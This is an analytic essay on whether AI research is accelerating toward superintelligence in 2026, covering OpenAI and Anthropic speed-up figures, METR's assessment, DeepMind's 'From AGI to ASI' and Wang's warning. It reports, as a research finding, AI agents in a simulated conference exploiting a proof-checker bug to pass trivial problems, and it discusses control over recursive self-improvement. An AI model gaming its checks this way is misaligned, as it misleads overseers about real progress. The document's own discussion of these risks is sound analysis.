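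In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues note, in keeping with his scepticism, that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. However, according to the summary of their paper on GovAI's website, OpenAI reported that its systems "routinely" complete tasks that take days. OpenAI had claimed that its systems could do such tasks, which could be true even if they often failed and needed a good deal of help.

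Both companies coupled these claims with warnings. On the weekend of the OpenAI announcement, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Amodei followed on 12 September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). He proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, an industry agreement on pace, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

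Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Three months earlier, in June, Anthropic had reserved the term for a system that designs its successor by itself and said that no such system existed. Amodei seems to have meant the milder process in which AI helps people build better AI. Readers who apply the June definition will think he meant that AI is about to develop its successors without human researchers.

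OpenAI's figures also suggest how hard a slowdown may be. In August it restricted work on its new model Astra, and within a week the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 per cent. Researchers used the freed machines for other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop.

### When a feedback loop accelerates

These figures don't show whether the loop would speed up by itself once AI did all the research. In a simple model, that depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Software quality here means the amount of research that AI can do on a fixed stock of chips. For quality to double once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the AI researchers are twice as productive after each doubling,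 so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

If r is 1, the growing difficulty and the growing workforce cancel out, and every doubling takes equally long. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer. With a first doubling of six months, the model gives these times:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Five doublings (32-fold) | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
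|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 59 months | 321 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 24 months | 38 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 17 months | 21 months |

Small differences in r hardly matter at first. After five doublings, progress at r = 1.2 is only six months ahead of progress at r = 1, so an observer could easily mistake one for the other. But ten doublings take about 27 years at r = 0.7 and about three years at r = 1.2.

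Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The simple model gives a similar result for r = 1.9, with a tenfold pace after 19 months. At r = 1.2 it takes a little over four years, which would give governments some time to notice the takeoff, unless the first doubling is much shorter than six months.

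The historical estimates of r come from research done by people. A laboratory that hires more people also gains variety, and Sutskever expected a million copies of himself to run into diminishing returns because they would lack it. If he is right, r would be lower for a workforce of copies than for human researchers.

### Chips, experiments and training runs

In the model, research depends only on labour, but AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, and each doubling of software quality requires experiments twice as large to tell good ideas from bad. It can run 50 a month after the first doubling and 25 after the second, however many AI researchers it has. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone cannot drive an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the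 largest training runs.

Nobody knows whether useful experiments must keep getting larger. Researchers already use very small experiments to predict some results at larger scale, and better methods might extend this. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson add that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. A laboratory that runs 100 experiments a month can still run 100 if they double in size while the computing power needed per unit of size halves. Eth and Davidson conclude that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even on a fixed stock of hardware.

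Training time is another limit, since a large run can take three months or more. In the model with r = 1.2, the seventh doubling takes exactly three months. To go faster, a company would have to shorten its training runs or keep improving one model after its main training. If each doubling took three months from then on, software quality would still grow 16-fold a year, but growth would no longer accelerate.

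Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) deals with this limit more generally. He calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and argues that economists' models have neglected it. Growth can become infinite at a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. At r = 1.2 the simple model puts infinitely many doublings into 55 months, which is impossible if designing, training and testing a new system takes even a day. Ord finds that such runaway growth is harder to get than the recent models imply. But growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, and that might be fast enough to take AI from human level to superintelligence in a year.

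*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 paper, models an economy in which research progress in one sector raises productivity in the others, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, automation can offset diminishing returns even where software improvements alone would not. This process depends on building factories and power stations, so it is likely to be slower than a feedback loop that runs inside one company's data centres.

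### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argued against the whole idea before any of these companies had published figures. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he says that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, which its defenders have not supplied. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a process speeds up only as much as its slowest part allows, and that physical resources run out. He adds that fast growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, as in chess.

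Thorstad's point about ideas is true of computer chips, agriculture and drug development, which all needed far more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate. But r already includes this effect. Even at r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 1.8 times as much effort as the last, and the workforce grows fast enough to supply it. Diminishing returns rule out an explosion only if they are steep enough, so the disagreement is about how steep they are, and Thorstad can fairly reply that the present measurements are poor.

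The steady gains from exponential growth seen in chess are compatible with acceleration. Suppose that each doubling of software quality adds one equal step of intelligence. At r = 1.2, the first five steps take 24 months and the next five about 13 and a half, so intelligence still rises faster and faster. But no estimate of r can settle how many steps separate a human-level AI from a superintelligence. Four steps would take about 20 months, but if there are four hundred, some physical limit will almost certainly stop progress first. A company that completely automates its research might therefore still be a long way from superintelligence.

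The objection that the slowest parts of research will limit its overall pace is the hardest to answer, because nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation. Chan and colleagues offer only theoretical work, in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks.

### How likely the September paper thinks it is

The 22 signatories of the paper by Chan and colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The part of the paper that weighs the evidence gives no percentage for its likelihood, and is less definite than many headlines. They find "a coherent pathway" to an explosion that fits the existing evidence, which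 they call preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect.

They are more confident about automation, and expect AI to do most, perhaps all, of the work of AI research within a few years. They think full automation should be taken seriously, but do not think it would certainly lead to an explosion. They say productivity gains so far have not reached the threshold for one, though newer systems are probably approaching it. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for an explosion.

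Press accounts emphasized the urgency of the paper's warning, and both Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, and Stan (2026), in *"The window for action may close"*, put it in their headlines. The headlines fairly reflect the paper's recommendations to governments but give little indication of how likely AI is to begin improving itself. A Korean report, 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, went further and presented as the researchers' own view that AI will mostly automate months-long research projects within two years. The paper attributes this forecast to "some tentative extrapolations" that point to the middle of 2028.

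The paper also gives reasons why an explosion might matter less than its name suggests. AI might become superhuman in mathematics and computer security long before it does in other fields. Even a generally superhuman system might have to wait for laboratory experiments, specialised materials and regulators. The paper's signatories still want governments to prepare, because the possible harm is so large. That argument requires only a modest probability of an explosion, so their agreement on policy does not show that they all expect one.

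The paper is more credible because people from competing companies and from universities accepted the same wording. The mix of signatories may also explain why that wording is cautious. Field (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading laboratories. The laboratory staff see more of the evidence, but they also have more reason to think their work is momentous.

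### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The strongest evidence against a large speed-up came from Anthropic itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. If the company's pace had not doubled even though its model wrote over four fifths of its code, the share of code written by AI was a poor guide to progress.

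In November 2026, news reports said that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as before. The finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. METR studied training compute, staffing and the results of unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

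METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Its main evidence was Anthropic's capability index, which combines scores from many tests. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

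On the simplest reading, that guess means that Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI and moves at 2 times its old pace with it, so AI would be making the company about two thirds faster than it would otherwise be. That is a large effect for a tool that barely existed two years earlier, but it is much smaller than the one Anthropic's staff reported. In informal polls, they told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

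The estimate also depends on how one analyses the tests. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR raised about its own result. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. However, METR thought the figure could instead be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

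The contrast with August is smaller than the headlines suggest. Brinsa reports that METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August report, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator from the numbers in that version. Given the uncertainty, 1.97 is effectively the same result as 2, and the public wording had made a close result sound clearly negative.

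Unreleased models account for part of the later rise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that adding them raised the estimate to about 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had given with its model Haiku 5.5. He concedes that with public models alone, one could still have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise not changed. Ord had warned about such hidden progress. Of Field's 25 researchers, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of their best research systems to themselves.

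Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This assumes the speed-up will keep growing, which a single estimate of its current size can't show. If Anthropic stayed at twice its old pace, ten years of progress would take five. In the model, the pace of progress also doubles, whatever the value of r, if total research effort starts to grow twice as fast. A company could achieve this for a while by giving everyone agents, even with r at 0.7, and then slow down as ideas became harder to find. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about them several times and had no confidence in that conclusion.

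Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. The company said publishing it could help other developers go faster. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

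Anthropic's response so far is a post by its co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He did not repeat the factor of two. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands against that policy. To estimate r, researchers would need the report to show how Anthropic divides its spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

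## Google DeepMind's paper "From AGI to ASI" and whether human level is a stage

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures concern the pace of research, not what happens once AI reaches human level. Fourteen researchers at Google DeepMind, including co-founder Shane Legg, addressed that question in June 2026 and revised their answer in November. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses how AI might develop after AGI, but does not try to predict when AGI will arrive. For this purpose, it assumes that somebody will have solved alignment, though it stresses that this is far from certain.

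"From AGI to ASI" sets AGI at the level of the median person and ASI above that of large groups of experts. It illustrates the higher bar with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. An ASI would reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because people with unlimited tools could meet any challenge by first building an ASI and giving it the problem.

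A machine as good as the best surgeon, tax lawyer and physicist, but no better, would far exceed the paper's definition of AGI and fall well short of its definition of ASI. "From AGI to ASI" has no name for such a machine and says none is needed.

### A scale with no mark at human level

Genewein and colleagues leave both thresholds rough because they think of intelligence as a continuum. They borrow a measure that Legg and Marcus Hutter, another of the authors, proposed in 2007. In simplified form it is

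score = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum runs over every task that a computer could set. V is the reward the system can expect on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Simpler tasks count for more, so a task with a 10-bit description has eight times the weight of one with a 13-bit description. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, favours the simpler ones and plans accordingly.

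No computer, however fast, could calculate this score exactly or run AIXI. "From AGI to ASI" uses the measure only to support a way of thinking in which the median person is one point on a scale that goes far higher, and nothing in the mathematics changes at that point.

On such a scale, a leap can only mean fast progress through the scores in between. An AI that improved in small steps would pass through the same scores whether it took a weekend or thirty years to get from AGI to ASI, so the continuum view isn't evidence for either speed. It does weaken the idea that AI would naturally pause at human level. Two systems with the same score can also be good at quite different things, so a machine with an average person's score may not resemble a person. "From AGI to ASI" predicts that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks, as today's models already are.

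The measure is awkward to apply to real work because it gives little weight to tasks that take a long time to describe. Running a hospital ward would count for almost nothing, while short puzzles would dominate the score. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for AI that has to be useful in ours. But their later discussion of speed doesn't depend on this measure.

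### Four routes from AGI to ASI

Companies could keep making models larger and giving them more data and computing power. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same result to about a third. Together these trends multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which "From AGI to ASI" rounds down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion.

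"From AGI to ASI" says nobody can say definitively how much AI's ability would grow if computing power grew tenfold a year. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability, AI improves steadily and needs one year for every such step between AGI and ASI. If ability grows in proportion to computing power, it also grows tenfold a year. Companies may run out of money, chips or electricity, and good training text may run short later this decade. Models could produce some of the missing material, much as Gwern described, and simulations could supply more, so the paper suggests the shortage may only slow progress.

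A less familiar obstacle, which co-author Alexander Lerchner proposed, is that models trained on human writing may be unable to form concepts that people have not. The authors imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no science from Newton or later. They think this model would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity. They are probably right, but people needed more than two centuries after Newton to get there, so a machine could fail this test and still match any individual scientist. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has suggested a fairer version, in which the AI gets the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. He said in 2025 that current systems would clearly fail it.

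Researchers might instead find a better method than training large networks in the present way. This route is the hardest to forecast. A new method may show its advantage only at large scale, so a company has to pay for a large test before it knows whether the method works. Ideas also get harder to find, as Thorstad argued. "From AGI to ASI" cites an estimate that keeping chips improving at their old rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But if effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after about fifteen months, though they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

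A third possibility is that large groups of AGIs become superintelligent together. Suppose individual models stop improving at human level but computing power keeps growing. By one estimate in the paper, the number of AIs that companies can run might grow 25-fold a year, which would turn a thousand copies into more than 15 million in three years. An organisation of 15 million such AIs, working tirelessly and sharing everything they learn, might outperform any human organisation even if none of them were a genius. It could count as an ASI by the paper's definition, but Bostrom would probably say that it is not one intellect, as he said of human companies.

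Groups of AIs have limits too, because they need more energy, computing power and coordination as they grow. Human organisations also benefit from the differences between their members, and "From AGI to ASI" calls it an open question how much copies of one model would gain from working together. Sutskever had the same doubt about a million copies of himself. The gain depends heavily on the task. A thousand copies can examine a thousand candidate drugs at once, but they can't speed up a proof in which every step depends on the one before.

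AI could also improve AI research itself. Slow experiments and training runs limit this, and "From AGI to ASI" points out that repeated self-training often levels off or makes a model worse. The revised version adds the problem of evaluation. Once AI is better than any person, nobody has the right answers to grade it against, and a system under strong pressure to improve may learn to exploit mistakes in the test.

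"From AGI to ASI" describes a simulated mathematics conference at which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, while some protested, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. An AI company that relied on the checker's score would have recorded a great advance in mathematics. Weak tests could also hide a real advance, because an ASI given only mundane tasks would look much like a good AGI.

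### How long the passage might take

Governments could deliberately slow all four routes, although "From AGI to ASI" says competition between countries may prevent this. The paper calls it implausible that progress would stall exactly at human level, since several obstacles would have to prove insurmountable. With low confidence, it predicts that AI will either level off before AGI or go on from AGI to a weak form of ASI "relatively smoothly". This assumes that self-improvement brings no dramatic acceleration. The paper doesn't rule out such an acceleration, which could make the transition quite rapid.

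The paper gives reasons to doubt a long halt at human level, but it doesn't support either a short or a long transition from AGI to ASI. According to its best-known sentence, the possibility of getting past AGI and into ASI "within the next decade or two cannot easily be dismissed". This concerns when ASI might arrive, which doesn't determine how long the transition would take. It is consistent with AGI in 2030 and ASI in 2045, fifteen years apart, and with AGI in 2035 and ASI in 2036, one year apart.

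Even if AI levelled off early, its effects could keep growing. "From AGI to ASI" estimates that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 after eight years and just under $1,000 after ten. The paper calls the result "Cognitive Industrialization". If the estimate is right, the economy could change hugely while the best systems hardly improved, and people might easily mistake this for a takeoff.

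### How people read the paper

Summaries of the paper were often more definite than the paper itself. PaperAgent's *Google Predicts AGI Could Reach ASI in as Few as 10 Years* turned a possibility that the paper did not dismiss into a prediction, and its headline makes the decade sound like the time between AGI and ASI. *Google DeepMind Maps the Path From AGI to Superintelligence*, a June 2026 blog post, instead presented the obstacles as reasons to expect a gradual continuum "rather than a singularity". *From AGI to ASI* discusses gradual progress at length, but it also treats an intelligence explosion as a real possibility.

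James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter Faster, Please! for readers who favour economic growth, welcomed the paper in *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. He was struck by its warning that ASI would not be omnipotent and might not be able to cure ageing or upload human brains. The disclaimer made him suspect that the authors consider ASI quite capable of such things. It is weak evidence of that, because readers of science fiction expect these feats and a careful author has reason to mention them. One of his readers, who found it hard to imagine people remaining central in a world with ASI, asked why he did not seem worried.

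Other researchers seem to have published few detailed replies to "From AGI to ASI" so far. The paper's revision is perhaps the most informative response to events. Early summaries listed six obstacles, and the revision added a seventh, the problem of evaluation, after swarms of agents misbehaved in real tests during the summer.

### Smith's claim that superintelligence is already here

In March 2026, three months before the paper came out, the economics blogger Noah Smith published the essay *Superintelligence is already here, today* on Noahpinion. He observes that computers were far better than people at arithmetic and memory long before anyone called them intelligent, but they lacked language, concepts and the ability to recognise loose patterns. He argues that language models now do these things roughly as well as people and still have a computer's speed and memory. They can therefore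 read a whole scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in every complex subject at once, which no person can do.

In Smith's view, language models may therefore have been only the "last mile" to superintelligence. He admits that people are still better at some tasks, but he notes that chimpanzees have better short-term memory than people and that his rabbit hears differences between sounds that he can't. Nobody concludes from this that humans aren't truly intelligent, and humans took over the planet without outdoing other animals at everything. Smith bets that AI could do the same today if it had permanent autonomy, long-term memory, capable robots, and control of the whole chain of production that makes AI.

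His evidence from science is more modest. He quotes a report that AI had helped move about 100 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems to "solved" since October 2025. Most of that help was sophisticated literature search, but in at least two cases a model proved something nobody had proved before, with little human input.

### AGI, ASI or neither

One system can get three different verdicts. Suppose an AI is better at mathematics than every living mathematician, about as good as a typical person at most other mental work, and worse than an ordinary office worker at processing expense claims because it fails to follow up on missing receipts.

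Genewein and colleagues would call a system with one weakness an AGI if it reached median performance on most tasks. Google (2025) similarly described AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Hassabis seems to set a higher standard. In an interview summarised in TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, he required all the cognitive abilities people have, and consistency across them, so the same system would not count as an AGI.

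This system is also not an ASI by the standards of Bostrom or "From AGI to ASI", since it is only average at most things. Zvi Mowshowitz expects superintelligence to do "approximately all of the things better than you". He allows for odd exceptions and for jobs that need a human being, but this system has far too many exceptions. Smith, however, could call it superintelligent. Anyone who combines his idea of superintelligence with Hassabis's idea of AGI could even say that AI has skipped AGI, without any machine having improved. Kilpatrick's forecast that a "jagged superintelligence" will arrive before AGI partly relies on the same combination.

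A critic can fairly object that Smith's argument relies on redefining "superintelligence." Bostrom's definition, for example, also includes general wisdom and social skills. If a machine that can talk needs only speed and memory to qualify, then superintelligence arrived with one of the chatbots of the past few years, and hardly any of its predicted effects followed.

Smith argues that superiority at everything is the wrong test for superintelligence, because no intelligence we know of would pass it. Sutskever made a similar point when he said that a human being is not an AGI. The argument is a good reply to anyone who refuses to worry about AI until it can do routine office work. It is weaker support for the claim that superintelligence is already here, since Smith's own conditions for a takeover include autonomy and long-term memory, which today's systems lack. Smith also thinks AI may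 never become much better than thoughtful people at taste and judgement. If so, superintelligence would have existed since 2026 by his definition, but might never arrive by the one in "From AGI to ASI".

### What may still be missing

Hassabis thinks AI probably needs "one or two more big breakthroughs" to reach AGI. He told Big Technology in January 2026 that these were likely to involve continual learning, better memory and a more efficient context window that keeps only what is important. According to *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, he also named long-term planning. He still saw plenty of room to improve existing techniques, so he expects to add to language models more than replace them. By the middle of the year he was predicting AGI for "maybe 2030, plus or minus a year", the early end of the five to ten years he had given in March 2025.

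It is hard to be that precise about discoveries nobody has made. If breakthroughs of the necessary size arrive at random, on average once every five years, the chance of at least one in the next four years is about 55 per cent, and the chance of at least two is about 19 per cent. The unprecedented number of people and amount of money now in the field may raise those odds. But the odds are lower if Hassabis's list, which he put forward tentatively, is incomplete.

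LeCun, who has since left Meta to start his own company, thinks language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. He says they lack a world model, an internal picture of how things work that lets a system predict the results of its actions and plan accordingly. Small children learn a great deal about falling cups and closed doors before they can read, and not much of it appears in text. LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the answer, a hundred-step answer will be correct about 37 per cent of the time, and a thousand-step answer almost never.

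Results from 2026 count against the argument about errors, at least in this simple form. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-assisted project that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checkable proofs. A system can work for that long because it runs tests, finds mistakes and goes back to correct them, so most errors no longer ruin the result. These results also suggest progress on long-term planning.

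But they come from work that a program can check, and they do little to answer LeCun's objection about the physical world. As for Hassabis's list, the November version of "From AGI to ASI" still names continual learning, very long texts and reliable planning as clear weaknesses of today's models. SSI may have made progress on continual learning, if the rumours about its model are right, but it has published no results.

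A missing ability could delay AGI but shorten the passage from AGI to ASI. If continual learning arrives in 2032, developers will add it to models that have had six more years to improve at mathematics, programming and everything else they already do well. The first system to pass Hassabis's test might then already be close to superintelligence. LeCun's view suggests a slower passage, because a new kind of system that learns mainly from the physical world might begin well below human level. He has often named the intelligence of a cat as a nearer goal.

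## Alexandr Wang's warning of November 2026 and the calls to ban or limit superintelligence

Hassabis and LeCun think AI still lacks abilities that people have, but Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and the head of its Superintelligence Labs, thinks a lack of intelligence is no longer the obstacle. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote in a post on X on 22 November 2026. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his list of what models still need to greatly surpass people at everything: "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". By plumbing he presumably meant connecting models to the data and tools a job requires.

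Wang expected AI to vastly outperform the best people and to contribute more than anyone else to progress in nearly every field. According to Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, he thought this would probably include AI research, so models would improve themselves. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He wrote that how humanity acted over the next year would have great consequences, which is a deadline for decisions rather than a predicted date for superintelligence.

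He asked the industry to do more work on safety, alignment and security, and to change its attitude. He called it lazy to think that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to build it safely. He said that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and that a good future would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

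Wang was reacting to a mathematical proof. On Friday 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on his website that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which is closely related to the prime numbers, have real part 1/2. If so, the primes are spread about as evenly along the number line as they can be. For instance, a standard formula for the number of primes below a trillion can then be wrong by at most about 1.1 million out of 37.6 billion.

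Alpöge chose the approach, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, but his proof used a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced this tool with a series of transformations, and credits Claude with working out how long the series had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and admitted that his account of Claude's part of the argument "might make zero sense".

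The machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, so instead of an ordinary proof he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the code contains no extra assumptions.

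Within a day, on 21 November, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the statement is identical to the definition already in Mathlib, and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several independent programs also accepted the proof, so a bug in one checker would not be enough to let a mistake through.

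James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said he was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was right, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, considers awarding the prize only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance, so the fact that it still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November does not indicate doubt. Some reports of Wang's post, including one by Common Dreams, still described the claim as unverified after the certification.

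### From one proof to every field

Wang called the Riemann hypothesis perhaps the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever devised. He reasoned that if AI can help solve it, AI is intelligent enough for AI research, which he considers far less demanding, and for almost everything else. Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that he had felt a similar shock in December 2024, when o3 began to solve the hardest problems in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. He thought those problems already required far more intelligence than most engineers and business people need at work.

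His argument assumes that what is hardest for people is also hardest for AI. But a proof is the best possible case for present methods because Lean can check each step, while nothing comparable checks the decisions of a judge or a hospital manager. The proof is strong evidence against the view that AI can only rearrange known mathematics. It also came early. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that some forecasters had expected the hypothesis to stand until 2035, and that a month before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested people and AI might prove it by 2050. Still, this is the kind of success that Kilpatrick's "jagged superintelligence" would produce, and a very gifted mathematician set the direction.

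Wang's AIME example also shows how long the other gaps can take to close. By his account, models had enough raw intelligence at the end of 2024 but needed about two more years of progress on know-how, context and practical skills to become useful general assistants. A single medical trial can last longer than that. If intelligence is no longer the bottleneck, adding more of it will speed up fields like medicine less than Wang expects, because progress will depend on how long the experiments take. He could reply that a more intelligent system needs fewer experiments. That may be true, but a system's mathematical proof can't show it, because mathematics doesn't require experiments.

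### Meta's position

Meta had predicted superintelligence before. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an open letter that developing superintelligence was "now in sight", and promised a "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own goals. The same year Wang told his staff in a memo that "Superintelligence is coming", as Storyboard18's *Who is Alexandr Wang?* (2025) reports, and reorganised Meta's AI division around research, products and infrastructure. The forecast in his 2026 post is only slightly stronger, but the concern about control has changed. Zuckerberg worried in 2025 that a few institutions might control superintelligence centrally, while Wang now worries that nobody will be able to control it.

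Wang's warning is harder to dismiss as hype than OpenAI's statements were, because he was praising a competitor's model. He did defend Meta in a second post, though, saying that he and Zuckerberg had made safety a top focus, delayed Meta's Muse model for months, and taken a leading part in the industry's accord on superintelligence. He added that Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories to use the vast majority of their computing power for serving customers rather than for recursive self-improvement.

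That last commitment is the easiest to check, but it is weak because it limits the share of computing power used for self-improvement, not the amount. If a company uses a fifth of its computing power for self-improvement and its total grows 2.5-fold in a year, a fifth of the new total will equal half of its current total.

### How people used the post

Elon Musk went further than Wang on the same day, posting "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived' as Meta AI chief warns*. Wang had written that it was arriving, and his list of remaining gaps implies that it was not yet here.

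Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, agreed with the post's main point but pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down, or that governments should make it. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a wider halt with China. His criticism is fair, since the head of a leading laboratory could change course at one company without waiting for the others. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected Wang's premise. "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," she wrote, and she said the real danger was the "technofascists" who control the software. Her fear of them would be just as reasonable if Wang were right about the technology, so it is little evidence that he is wrong.

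Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies would have to warn about "the catastrophic consequences of inaction". She called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded both, along with a national moratorium on data centres. He cited Hinton, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. According to Common Dreams, Hinton had recently warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

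Ansari left out Wang's conditions. Wang had written about self-improvement without constraints, strongly believed that a good outcome was possible, and had addressed the industry, not Congress. But a politician can accept an expert's account of a danger without accepting his remedy, and Wang's account does support outside rules if the companies won't leave the default path by themselves. To justify a ban on that basis, Ansari also needs to show that weaker rules would fail. Wang's conditions didn't apply to Sanders's argument, which relied on Hinton, who doesn't work for an AI company and has been much blunter about the danger.

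### Proposals for a ban

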